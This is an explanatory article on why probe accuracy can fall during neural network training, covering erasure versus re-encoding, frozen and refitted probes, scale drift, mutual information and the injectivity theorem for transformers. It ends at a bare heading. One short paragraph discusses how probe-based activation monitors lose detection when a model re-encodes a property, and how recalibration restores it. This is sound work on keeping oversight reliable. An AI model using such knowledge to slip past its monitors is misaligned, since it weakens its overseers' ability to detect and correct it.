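# When probe accuracy falls during training: erased or re-encoded information

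## What might have happened when a probe's accuracy falls?

Probing is a method for studying what a neural network represents internally. A network turns each input into long lists of numbers, and researchers train a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the input from those numbers, such as whether a word is a noun or what kind of object a photograph shows. They can repeat this on copies of the network saved at successive points in training to see how the probe's accuracy changes. In many cases accuracy rises and levels off, but in some it rises and later falls. When it falls, the network may have lost the information, or it may still hold it in a form that this kind of probe cannot read. Researchers cannot tell which happened from accuracy alone.

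### Representations, checkpoints and probes

A network consists of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the output of the layers before it. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. A representation is the vector for a given input at a given layer and position. Training changes the network's weights, the numbers that govern these computations, in many thousands of small steps, so the same sentence yields different representations early and late in training. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment.

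*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probe as a function g that maps f_l(x), the representation of input x at layer l of a network f, to a predicted property z. For example, f might classify whether a review is favourable, while g predicts the part of speech of each word in it. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe learns.

Probes differ in how complex a function of the vector they can compute. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum, so the boundary between two answers is flat in the space of representations. A nonlinear probe first passes the vector through one or more hidden layers, so its boundary can curve. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained both kinds on 25 language models, using a linear regression with a penalty on large weights and a small network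 with 64 hidden units.

To plot probe accuracy over training, a researcher runs the same labelled inputs through every checkpoint, collects the representations, trains a probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. A refitted probe is trained anew at each checkpoint, while a frozen probe is trained at one checkpoint and applied unchanged to the others. The number of probes grows quickly. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) followed nine linguistic tasks through 58 checkpoints of BERT, an early language model, with five random starting points each, which took 2,610 probing runs.

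Li and Subramani found both kinds of curve in OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Probes for inflection (plural, past tense and so on) scored high from the earliest checkpoint and improved slightly. Probes for the lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share, scored best at early checkpoints and then tended to decline. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) found a similar decline in an image network in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*. They trained the network to sort photographs of ten classes into two arbitrary groups. The information their decoder could extract about the ten classes rose at first, then fell around the hundredth pass through the data until the decoder could extract only the group.

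### Mutual information

To say that a network lost a property, one needs a measure that does not depend on the choice of probe. Mutual information is the usual candidate. It states how much the representation reduces uncertainty about the property, for an observer with unlimited computing power, and Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, propose it as the quantity that probing ought to estimate:

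I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Here T is the property and R is the representation. H(T), the entropy of T, is the uncertainty about T before anyone looks at R. It is one bit for a fair coin and three bits for eight equally common word classes. H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains after an ideal observer has studied R. If one bit of uncertainty about the eight classes remains, R carries two bits of information about them.

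Nobody can compute H(T|R) directly for a real network, because nobody knows the true probabilities. A probe's cross-entropy, which measures how much probability the probe gives to the right answers, can serve as a substitute. Pimentel and colleagues show that this cross-entropy equals H(T|R) plus a penalty for the difference between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. The number of bits a probe extracts is therefore the mutual information minus this penalty, which is never negative.

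A falling curve is hard to interpret mostly because the information a probe extracts equals the mutual information minus a penalty, and either could have changed. Suppose a probe extracts 1.8 bits at an early checkpoint and 1.1 bits at a later one. The mutual information may have dropped by 0.7 bits, or it may have stayed at 2 bits while the penalty grew from 0.2 to 0.9. The most that a stated class of probes can extract is called usable information. Accuracy, the percentage of right answers, is a coarser score and has the same ambiguity.

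Mutual information also stays the same under any invertible map. If you can compute the old representation from the new one, the two carry the same information about any property, even if a probe's accuracy differs greatly between them.

### Five candidate explanations

Erasure is a fall in the mutual information between the representations and the property. Even the best possible decoder becomes worse at telling apart inputs that differ in the property, and no later computation on the representations alone can recover the lost information. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports a possible case, in which a training objective pulled a model's activations towards a lossy reconstruction of themselves. Refitted linear probes lost accuracy, while the model predicted text as well as before. Erasure is plausible here because the objective reduces whatever variation the reconstruction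 leaves out.

A network can also re-encode information, keeping all of it but changing its format. The mildest form is a change of coordinates, in which the network rotates, stretches or shifts the space of representations. Dingeto also observed this. As a model continued training, the accuracy of frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps, but an affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift) between old and new activations restored their performance in all nine cases. Rotation alone undid about half of the drift.

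A linear change of coordinates would barely affect a refitted linear probe. If the new representation is an invertible matrix times the old one, plus a constant, new weights exist that reproduce all the old scores. A penalty on large weights or a shortage of examples can keep the probe from finding them. If neither explains the drop in a refitted probe's accuracy, then either the format changed in a nonlinear way or something other than re-encoding happened.

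The network may still encode the property, but the signal may have shrunk relative to the rest of the vector. If a network stores a bit as 0 or 0.001, the bit is fully recoverable in exact arithmetic but lost when the values are rounded to two decimals. A probe with a penalty on large weights can lose accuracy well before the signal gets that small, because a difference a hundred times smaller needs weights a hundred times larger to produce the same output.

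Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, work out how shrinkage and overlap combine. They treat each feature as a direction in the space of representations. A feature's allocated capacity is the squared dot product of its vector with itself, divided by the sum of its squared dot products with all feature vectors, including its own. A feature at right angles to all others has capacity 1, whatever its length. Suppose two features have length 1 and the cosine between their directions is 0.6. Each has capacity 1/(1 + 0.36), or about 0.74. If one is halved in length, its capacity drops to about 0.41, and a readout along its own direction picks up more of the neighbour than of the feature. In exact arithmetic, a readout tilted away from the neighbour still recovers both, so low capacity means that interference makes the feature harder to read, not that the feature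 has been erased.

Shrunken features can also slow down a decoder trained in small steps, even when they are no less decodable. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026), a study of an alternative to the standard training algorithm, therefore freezes the features and measures both how well a separately fitted decoder performs and how well the network's own output layer performs after 3,000 further updates.

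The property may also have moved to another layer. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained probes that weight all the layers of BERT, and tracked the average depth of the layers each task relied on. Between 100 and 1,000 training steps, the average sank into the lower half of the network for every task. It then climbed until about step 10,000. Much later the tasks separated, with topic moving towards lower layers and sentiment towards higher ones. A probe that reads only one layer can lose accuracy when the property moves like this. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), for instance, reads layer 24 of a 32-billion-parameter model at every checkpoint in its main comparison. This keeps the measurement constant, but accuracy could fall because the property moved to another layer. One analysis in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) chooses the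 best layer afresh at each checkpoint, which guards against this problem but no longer tracks a single layer.

Information can move between positions as well as layers. Li and Subramani read each word at its last token, and Pythia's tokenizer splits about 39% of the words in their English data into several tokens. If training shifted a word's identity to its first token, their probe's accuracy would fall. Relocation also overlaps with the other explanations, because upper layers compute on the output of lower layers. A property that becomes readable at layer 20 must still be present at layer 10 in some format, at that position or another. But a property that remains readable only at layer 10 may well be gone from layer 20.

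Lastly, the measurement may be flawed, for example because the probe had too few examples or because its early accuracy came from memorising words. Several of these can happen at once, and the accuracy curve shows only their combined effect.

### Two bits, stored three ways

A small example shows how much the information a network stores can differ from what a probe can read. Let a and b be two independent fair coin tosses, written as 0 or 1, and let a be the property of interest. At an early checkpoint, the network stores the pair (a, b). A linear probe that thresholds only the first number, at one half, predicts a correctly every time.

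Suppose the network's task is to report whether the two tosses differ. The number c = a XOR b is useful for this task because it is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. At a later checkpoint, the network stores (c, b) instead of (a, b). This loses no information, because a can be computed as c XOR b. The mutual information between the stored pair and a is 1 bit both before and after the change.

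For a linear probe the change is drastic. It computes a score w₁c + w₂b + k and answers a = 1 when the score is positive. To get all four equally likely cases right it would have to satisfy four conditions:

- c = 0, b = 0, where a = 0: k < 0
- c = 1, b = 0, where a = 1: w₁ + k > 0
- c = 0, b = 1, where a = 1: w₂ + k > 0
- c = 1, b = 1, where a = 0: w₁ + w₂ + k < 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2k > 0, and adding the outer two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2k < 0. No weights can satisfy both inequalities. *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (Seilkhan and Taizhanov, 2026) gives a version of this proof and traces the observation to Minsky and Papert. A linear rule can still get three of the four cases right. For example, "answer 1 when c + b exceeds one half" is wrong only when both numbers are 1. The best linear accuracy has therefore fallen from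 100% to 75%.

Logistic regression, the most common linear probe, does worse still. It outputs a probability, and training penalises it for confidence in wrong answers. Neither b nor c alone helps predict a, because a is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of either one. The weights with the lowest expected loss are therefore all zero, and the probe outputs a probability of one half for every input. Its cross-entropy is 1 bit, the same as the entropy of a, so it extracts 0 bits of information about a.

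Adding one hidden layer fixes this. Suppose the first hidden unit computes u = c + b, the second computes v = c + b − 1 with negative results set to zero, and the output is u − 2v. The output is then 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four cases, which matches a. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) describes the geometry of such a solution. The network merges the two points that need the answer 1, which leaves three points on a line, and then bends the line so that a straight cut can separate the merged point from the other two. Seilkhan and Taizhanov compared a network with a hidden layer to logistic regression on a noisy version of the problem, with 100 points scattered around each corner. The network classified the test points perfectly, and logistic regression failed.

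Suppose the later checkpoint stores (b, b) instead. Because b is independent of a, the mutual information with a is zero, and no decoder can predict a better than by guessing.

| What the network stores | Mutual information with a | Best linear threshold | Best logistic regression | Probe with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 1 bit | 100% | 1 bit (approached as the weights grow) | 100% |
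| (a XOR b, b) | 1 bit | 75% | 0 bits | 100% |
| (b, b) | 0 bits | 50% | 0 bits | 50% |

Logistic regression gives 0 bits both for a format that keeps all the information about a and for one that keeps none. In the middle row, a XOR b becomes easier to read as a becomes harder to read, and the accuracy of a linear probe for a XOR b would rise from 75% to 100% over the same stretch of training. Someone who probed only for a would see accuracy fall and miss that the network had rearranged its contents to suit its task.

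Real representations have thousands of dimensions, which often makes the contrast weaker. A wide network has room to represent a, b and a XOR b in separate directions, and researchers have found that linear probes can often read such XOR combinations in trained models. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy network in which a linear readout recovers both a plain input feature and its XOR with another, but the XOR needs much larger weights, so a probe with a penalty on weights tends to favour the plain feature. A nonlinear change of format in a large model may therefore lower a linear probe's accuracy by only a few points, rather than to chance as it does in two dimensions.

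### What "forgot" and "discarded" claim

Researchers have often taken low probe scores to mean that the information is absent. Belinkov quotes a 2018 paper by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema in which low accuracy "suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Belinkov also quotes a 2017 paper in which Adi and colleagues make the same inference but then weaken it, in parentheses, to "not encoded in a useful way". The weaker claim is safer, because the two-bit network that stores (a XOR b, b) is a counterexample to the stronger one.

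Kleinman and colleagues write that their image network "forgets" the ten classes and later describe the information as discarded. They have better grounds than most for saying this, because their decoder was a small nonlinear network, which could ordinarily still read the information after a change as simple as the XOR above. But they also point out that a representation can hold the same information in a form that takes a simple or a complex transformation to read, and their measure is a lower bound on mutual information. They observed a loss only for decoders of about that size. Dingeto, in the experiment with the lossy reconstruction, goes further and concludes from the failure of refitted linear probes that the information itself is gone. That may be correct, given what the objective does to the activations, but the probes do not establish it, since linear probes would fail in the same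 way after a nonlinear re-encoding.

If a monitor stops detecting a property because the model has re-encoded it, recalibrating the monitor restores detection. Dingeto recommends building this step into any probe-based monitoring of a model still in training. Recalibration doesn't help if the property has been erased at the monitored layer. When the goal is to remove a property, such as a sensitive attribute of the people in the data, a low score on a linear probe isn't enough to show success, because a better decoder might still recover it. In continual learning, where a network learns one task after another, Masip and colleagues argue that realigning the readouts can recover lost performance if the features have kept their full capacity.

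The word "forgetting" also suggests that the network has lost something it once learned, such as a fact or a skill. A probe on representations measures only what the network's activations carry about the current input. Kleinman's network still receives the whole photograph at the last checkpoint, and Pythia still receives the word "walked". When information is erased, the network no longer passes a distinction up to the layer under study, but its weights may still contain much of what they would need to draw that distinction again.

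## Could the fall come from the probe?

A probe's score depends on how a researcher fitted the probe as well as on what the network stores, so the score can fall even when the property is as readable as before. The simplest case is a frozen probe.

### Frozen and refitted probes

A refitted linear probe can make up for any invertible linear change of coordinates, and one line of algebra shows why. Write wᵀh for the score that a probe with weights w gives a representation h, and suppose that training multiplies every representation by a matrix A with inverse A⁻¹. Then

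wᵀh = (A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ(Ah)

where A⁻ᵀ is A⁻¹ with rows and columns swapped. The right-hand side multiplies out to wᵀA⁻¹Ah, and A⁻¹A cancels. So for every probe on the old representations there is a probe on the new ones, with weights A⁻ᵀw, that gives each input the same score. The reverse also holds, and the best linear probe is exactly as good as before.

A frozen probe keeps the old w and computes wᵀAh, which may be unrelated to the property. For example, a probe might read a from a representation of two independent numbers (a, b). Rotating the representation by 90 degrees changes it to (−b, a). The frozen probe now reads −b and does no better than guessing, while a refitted probe puts its weight on the second number and makes no mistakes.

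Such rotations do happen during training. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues refitted probes at successive checkpoints of BERT and measured the angle between the directions the probes used at one checkpoint and the next. The angle was around 45° between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and 5° to 20° at the end of training. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a test in Pythia-70m, a small language model, of a readout transferred between steps 3,000 and 143,000. Its explained variance was 0.91 at its own checkpoint and −0.86 at the other, which is worse than always guessing the average. A fitted rotation raised the latter to 0.73. The remaining shortfall may not be lost information, because training can also stretch the space. Dingeto fully restored frozen probes with affine maps and found that the repair needed a change other than rotation along roughly 16 to 64 directions.

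Some frozen probes still work on later checkpoints. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes probes that predict a model's benchmark performance from its activations. One trained at step 200,000 still had an AUROC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Another probe design in the paper dropped from 0.67 to 0.56.

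When both frozen and refitted probes lose accuracy, the difference between their losses gives a rough estimate of how much is due to drift. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* follows a 7-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning on code. The accuracy of a probe frozen at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of refitted probes fell from 0.864 to 0.792, so refitting removed about half of the loss. A linear change of coordinates cannot explain the other half, but the fitting procedure might, and the paper avoids dividing the loss into rotation and missing information. In another test on the same training run, refitted probes showed no detectable trend, so the remaining drop of 0.072 is not a firm result. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that after ordinary fine-tuning, retrained probes recover most of the accuracy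 that frozen probes lose.

A frozen probe can fail even when the network has not changed. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, researchers trained probes to identify which of nine numbered sentences they had disturbed inside a network with random, untrained weights. On fresh numbered text, the frozen probes scored 20.6% to 28.9%, where chance is 11.1%. When the researchers removed the numbering from the same text, the scores fell to between 11.1% and 12.2%. Removing the numbering also shortened the input and shifted every position, so the missing numbers may not have caused the drop. The researchers conclude that a failed transfer does not establish that the information is absent.

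### Shrinking signals and fixed penalties

The invariance argument applies to a refitted probe with enough data and no penalty on its weights. Researchers often add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. If activations shrink tenfold along the direction that carries the property, the probe needs a weight ten times larger to compensate, which raises the penalty on that weight a hundredfold. If the penalty's strength stays fixed, the fitted weight will be smaller than the one needed.

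A smaller weight on its own only makes the probe less confident, which worsens its cross-entropy but doesn't change its answers. Accuracy drops when the representation also contains a larger, less reliable clue. Suppose the label is +1 or −1. One entry of the vector stores it exactly, and a second entry, also +1 or −1, matches it 80% of the time. A researcher fits the probe by minimising the mean squared error plus 0.02 times the sum of the squared weights. If the exact entry has size 1, it contributes 0.97 to the output and the clue contributes 0.02, so the probe is always right. If the exact entry shrinks to 0.1 and the probe is refitted, the contributions become 0.24 and 0.44. The clue then outweighs the exact entry whenever the two disagree, and accuracy falls to 80%. The vector still stores the label exactly, and multiplying the first entry by ten would bring accuracy back to 100%.

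Scale can drift like this in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, because it has little effect on what they compute. In the common design, each block first rescales its input to a standard size. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that the next block therefore depends far more on the vector's direction than on its length, and that a single entry can grow very large without changing the computation much. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) attributes the growth of activations late in training to this same weak dependence on scale. A probe that reads the raw vector skips the rescaling, so drift can affect its output.

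Whether a signal seems to fade during training can depend on the unit of measurement. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) compares neuron activations in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained on program code, on 169 Python constructs, such as the "for" of a loop, with activations on the same word in a comment, a string or another role. Over training, the difference shrank for 148 constructs and roughly halved for the loop's "for". But each neuron's ordinary spread of activations shrank too, and when measured in units of that spread, the difference grew for 144 of the 169 constructs.

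Normalising the vectors may have little effect on probe scores. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) compares syntax probes on raw and normalised vectors at each layer of a model. The best score was 0.7755 on raw vectors and 0.7741 on normalised ones. The scores differed by more than 0.015 only in the deepest layers, where the vectors grow sharply.

One remedy is to standardise each entry before fitting the probe, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) does this because variances differed so much between layers that comparisons became less reliable. Standardising would fix the two-entry example, but it helps much less when the shrunken direction is spread across many entries, because each entry's variance then comes mostly from other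 features.

Dropping the penalty causes other problems. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) found that weakly penalised linear probes on BERT fit their training data much better than new data. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) warns that unpenalised probes amplify noise along directions in which the activations barely vary. Standardising the activations can contribute to this. Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe* that converting a probe's weights back to the original scale divides each weight by the standard deviation of its activation entry, which enlarges the weights on entries that barely vary.

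### Noise tolerance and margin

When a probe is nearly always right, its accuracy can also stay flat while the signal weakens or strengthens. Two studies from 2026 measured how the signal changes in such cases.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, one for every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000. The probes had to distinguish sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Reblitz-Richardson then added random noise of increasing size to the test activations and recorded the smallest tested size at which accuracy fell below 60%. This size, called the critical noise, measures fragility, and a lower value means a more fragile representation.

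Mean accuracy over the layers was already 94% at step 4,000 and hardly moved after that. Critical noise averaged 18.3 at step 4,000, 11.9 at step 15,000 and 4.7 at step 36,000. Most of this fall happened because the activations shrank, so less noise was enough to destroy the distinction. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations to the same typical size at every layer and checkpoint and retrained the probes, critical noise was essentially flat, going from 13.8 to 15.0. Reblitz-Richardson nevertheless recommends the raw measure for comparisons within one layer, including comparisons across checkpoints. The rescaling result is a reason to doubt that advice, since scale evidently changes during training.

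Fragility shows some differences that accuracy misses. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned an early checkpoint on three kinds of text: moral stories, repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and non-moral prose. Probe accuracy ended at 74% or 75% in every case. With scale controlled, critical noise was 1.37 after the repeated statements, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 after the other two. The 95% interval for the difference between stories and statements was 0.01 to 0.91, which barely excludes zero.

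An example's margin is its distance from the probe's decision boundary, positive if the example is on the correct side. Wilam measured margins for 164 Python constructs, using probes that separated each construct from other uses of the same word.

| OpenCoder-1.5B after | Median probe accuracy | Median margin |
|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.653 | 3.2 |
| 4.19 billion tokens | 0.998 | 13.8 |
| 83.9 billion tokens | 0.999 | 16.5 |
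| 2,034 billion tokens | 0.999 | 14.8 |

The late decline in margins affected 149 of the 164 constructs but did not show up in accuracy. It is not a sign of erasure, because the probes still separate nearly every example. Wilam notes that the decline begins at about the point where the raw size of the model's responses starts to fall, so shrinkage may explain it. Margins in a probe's own units also depend on the size of its weights, and therefore on the penalty applied to them.

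A sudden fall in accuracy may therefore be the delayed result of a slow decline in scale. Critical noise and margin can reveal the decline earlier, but they must be corrected for scale to show whether the property has become harder to separate from everything else in the vector.

### Examples, classes and location

The sweep probes in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* were each trained on 288 examples and read vectors of 5,120 entries. With fewer examples than entries, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of its training set. Its accuracy on new inputs then depends on the regularization penalty and on how much the property stands out from other variation. If other features grow during the model's training, the same 288 examples can produce a less accurate probe even if the best possible probe is as accurate as before.

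It is hard to settle in theory how many examples are enough. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) use a worst-case bound on the gap in accuracy between a fitted probe and the best one of its kind. For vectors of 4,096 entries and a gap of at most 0.05, they arrive at 40,000 examples. This is too low to guarantee that gap, because they count the possible probes as 2³² times the number of weights, while weights that vary independently allow 2³² to the power of that number. With the corrected count, the same formula gives about 73 million examples, far more than anyone collects. Their recipe seems more useful as a rule of thumb. They run a small pilot, take half the observed difference between two probes as the allowed gap, and solve for the number of examples. In their case studies, datasets of the recommended size always gave more than an 80% chance of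 detecting the difference.

Accuracy can also understate a probe's decline when the classes are unequal in size. Suppose 10% of examples are positive, and a probe finds half of them with no false positives. Its accuracy is 95%, and its balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two classes, is 75%. If it later answers "negative" every time, accuracy drops only to 90%, while balanced accuracy drops to 50%. In Jiang's experiments on counting brackets in Python code, where most of the possible counts were rare or absent, the two measures differed by up to 0.55. *Why2Speak* (2026) favors AUROC for such data because it does not depend on the probe's decision threshold.

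Researchers can also give rare classes more weight when fitting the probe. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), this changed AUROC by between −2.1 and +0.4 points, depending on the dataset and on whether the probe was applied to another model. If the weighting changes between checkpoints, that change alone can produce a small fall.

The choice of layer matters more. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* finds that in Pythia-1.4B the gap between the best layer and the final layer widened steadily over pretraining, to 0.317, so a curve from the final layer would understate the late checkpoints most. Picking the best layer at each checkpoint also has a weakness. Where probes are perfect at several layers, as Jiang observes, a tie-break decides which one counts as best, so a change in the best layer is not evidence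 that the property moved.

### Checks to run before interpreting a fall

The first check is to refit the probe at both checkpoints on the same labelled inputs, with the same text format and class weighting. A researcher can save the activations once and run all the fits on them, so the remaining checks take little compute. Fitting probes at every layer, and at every token position that might carry the property, can catch information that has moved. Reporting balanced accuracy or AUROC alongside cross-entropy distinguishes wrong answers from lower confidence. A control task with random labels indicates how much of the early score the probe could have achieved by memorising.

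Each checkpoint needs its own sweep over several penalty strengths, with the strength chosen on validation data. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) is a good example, though it compares layers rather than checkpoints. Its probes showed a sharp jump in accuracy between layers 8 and 9. Refitting them on 45 datasets at five penalty strengths, spanning a factor of 10,000, left a jump of 0.291 to 0.321 every time, so the penalty had not caused it.

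The range of strengths must also be wide enough. In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, the chosen strength was at the edge of the range in 45 of 120 fits, so a better one may have lain outside it. The study also confirms that each fit had converged, which matters because shrunken features can slow the optimiser.

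Next, the researcher can refit both probes on a quarter, a half and all of the examples. If the accuracy gap between the checkpoints narrows as the number of examples grows, a shortage of examples explains at least part of the fall.

Dingeto used affine maps to repair frozen probes, and the same kind of map can help check whether the fall comes from the probe. A researcher can fit a map from the new activations to the old ones, then apply the old probe to the result. Fitting the map requires no labels, so it can use far more text than fitting a probe. A linear probe applied after an affine map is itself a linear probe on the new activations. If this combination matches the old accuracy on held-out examples, then a linear probe that good exists at the new checkpoint, and any lower score from a refitted probe comes from the fitting. If it doesn't match, the result is inconclusive, because the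 map may have been a poor one.

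## Can training make a network erase information about its input?

If a refitted probe with enough examples and a well-chosen penalty still loses accuracy, the network may have erased the information or re-encoded it. Information theory limits how a network can lose information. For one large family of language models, a theorem rules out any loss if the arithmetic is exact.

### The data-processing inequality

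If a network computes a representation R from an input X, then R cannot carry more information about a property T than X does. This is the data-processing inequality:

I(T;R) ≤ I(T;X)

The proof splits the information that X and R jointly carry about T in two ways:

I(T;X) + I(T;R|X) = I(T;R) + I(T;X|R)

The term I(T;R|X) is the information R adds about T for an observer who already has X. Such an observer can compute R from X, so the term is zero and I(T;X) = I(T;R) + I(T;X|R). The last term, which is never negative, is the amount of information lost, meaning what X would still add about T for an observer who already has R. In the earlier two-bit example, it is one bit for the network that stores (b, b).

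The same reasoning applies from one layer to the next. A layer may lose information, but it doesn't have to, and an invertible layer loses none.

In a transformer, the inequality holds only for the states of all positions taken together. Attention copies information between positions, so the vector at one position can gain information from layer to layer. Pimentel and colleagues use the sentences "love is blind" and "greed can blind love", where "love" is the subject of the first and the object of the second. The vector for "love" that enters the first layer contains only the word and its position, which do not determine its role. Higher layers combine it with the other words, so its role can become readable there.

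The inequality also does not relate one checkpoint to the next, because each checkpoint computes its representation afresh from the input. A later representation may carry less information about T, the same amount, or more. For example, a network that stores (b, b) at step 1,000 can store (a, b) at step 2,000, because a is still part of every input. The inequality therefore neither rules out erasure during training nor makes it permanent.

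### What a later layer reveals about an earlier one

If a probe can decode a property from layer 20 of a checkpoint, the property can also be decoded from layer 10 of the same checkpoint. Running layers 11 to 20 on the layer 10 states and then applying the probe gives exactly the same accuracy as probing layer 20 directly.

This turns the inequality into a test. Suppose there are eight equally common word classes, which have 3 bits of entropy, and a probe at layer 20 has a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits on new examples. Layer 20 then carries at least 2.6 bits about the class and, by the inequality, so does layer 10. If a linear probe at layer 10 extracts only 1 bit, the layer carries at least 1.6 more bits that the probe doesn't extract. If the probe at layer 10 extracted 2.5 bits at an earlier checkpoint, the drop to 1 bit doesn't show that the layer now carries less than 2.5 bits.

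The test works in one direction only, because layer 10 may contain properties that layer 20 has lost. It also applies to a whole layer rather than a single position, because the property may reach layer 20 from a token that the probe at layer 10 does not read. Finally, the test requires that layer 20 depend on the input only through layer 10. Standard transformers meet this condition because their residual connections add a layer's input to its output and do not bypass the layer's state. Some image networks have connections that skip several layers, so the test must also include the states that those connections carry past layer 10.

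### Why two sentences rarely share a representation

Pimentel and colleagues argue that a network such as BERT loses no information about its input. They assume that no two words in context get the same vector. There are only countably many possible sentences but uncountably many real-valued vectors, so there are enough vectors for every sentence to have its own. Even if each vector were drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution, the probability of drawing the same one twice would be zero.

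If the assumption holds, the map from a sentence S to its vectors BERT(S) has an inverse. Applying the data-processing inequality twice gives

I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T;S)

The amounts of information at the two ends are equal, so every amount between them is equal too. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself.

Their own measurements show how badly probes can underestimate the information in a vector. Under the assumption, BERT's vectors must carry at least as much information about a word's part of speech as those of fastText, an older method that gives each word a single vector whatever its context. Yet in six of eleven languages, the estimates were lower for BERT, though in Telugu the difference was almost nil. For Turkish, the researchers trained 50 nonlinear probes on each kind of vector and kept the best.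 The uncertainty remaining about part of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. The apparent deficit of 0.13 bits reflects the difficulty of training a probe on limited data. A drop of similar size between two checkpoints could have the same cause.

The assumption that a network's vectors are random draws does not hold for a trained network, because training selects the weights. It might select weights that map sentences to the same vector when their differences do not matter for the task. Pimentel and colleagues also set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

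### The injectivity theorem

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) study decoder-only transformers, the design of most current language models, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. They prove that if the initial weights are random, then with probability one the map from prompts to last-token vectors is injective, meaning that any two different prompts produce different vectors, and that it remains injective after any finite number of training steps.

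The proof starts from the fact that the vector for a given prompt is a real-analytic function of the network's weights, because it is built from additions, multiplications, exponentials and similar operations. Real-analytic means that near every point the function equals a convergent power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume. For example, xy − 1 is zero only along a curve in the plane, and a point chosen at random from a square has zero probability of lying on that curve.

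Nikolaou and colleagues apply this to the squared distance between the vectors of two prompts, as a function of the weights. The prompts collide where this distance is zero. One choice of weights that separates the prompts is enough to show that the distance is not zero everywhere. If the last tokens differ, setting all weights above the embeddings to zero makes the last vector equal to the embedding of the last token. If the prompts differ only earlier, one attention head can copy information from the first mismatch to the last position. The weights at which two given prompts collide therefore have measure zero. Because the vocabulary and context length are limited, there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights at which at least one pair collides also have measure zero. The probability that random initial weights produce a collision is therefore zero.

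Training could still move the weights to values that produce a collision. A step of gradient descent moves the weights θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η is the step size. Some steps merge different starting points. For example, if the loss is 2θ², its gradient is 4θ, and a step of size 1/4 takes every starting value to zero. Training would have to merge a transformer's starting weights in a similar way for a random start to end in a collision with positive probability.

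The Jacobian determinant of the step measures how much it expands or shrinks small volumes of weight space, and it is zero where the step flattens them. In the example it is zero everywhere. For a transformer, Nikolaou and colleagues show that the determinant is real-analytic and that it is positive when all weights are zero, so it can be zero only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else the step doesn't flatten the space, so only a measure-zero set of starting weights can lead to a collision. The same argument applies to every later step, whatever examples each training batch contains.

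The proof requires smooth activation functions, the nonlinear functions inside each layer. Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed 18 language models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, and found that all of them use smooth ones. Someone can still build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. The guarantee also covers only finitely many training steps, so two vectors could still get closer and closer without ever becoming identical.

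Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to each layer separately and to smooth optimisers such as Adam. The extension does not cover clipped gradients or low-precision updates. Large training runs commonly use both, so the theorem describes an idealised version of them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the argument from hidden states to the probabilities a model assigns to the next token.

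Each position's vector depends only on the text up to that point, so it is also the last-token vector of that text, and the theorem covers every position. In exact arithmetic, the vector for "walked" identifies the whole text up to and including "walked", and with it the lexeme "walk". The falling accuracy of Li and Subramani's lexeme probes in Pythia and OLMo-2, both decoder-only models with smooth activations, would then have to come from a change in how the lexeme is encoded or a problem with the probe.

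### Searching for collisions

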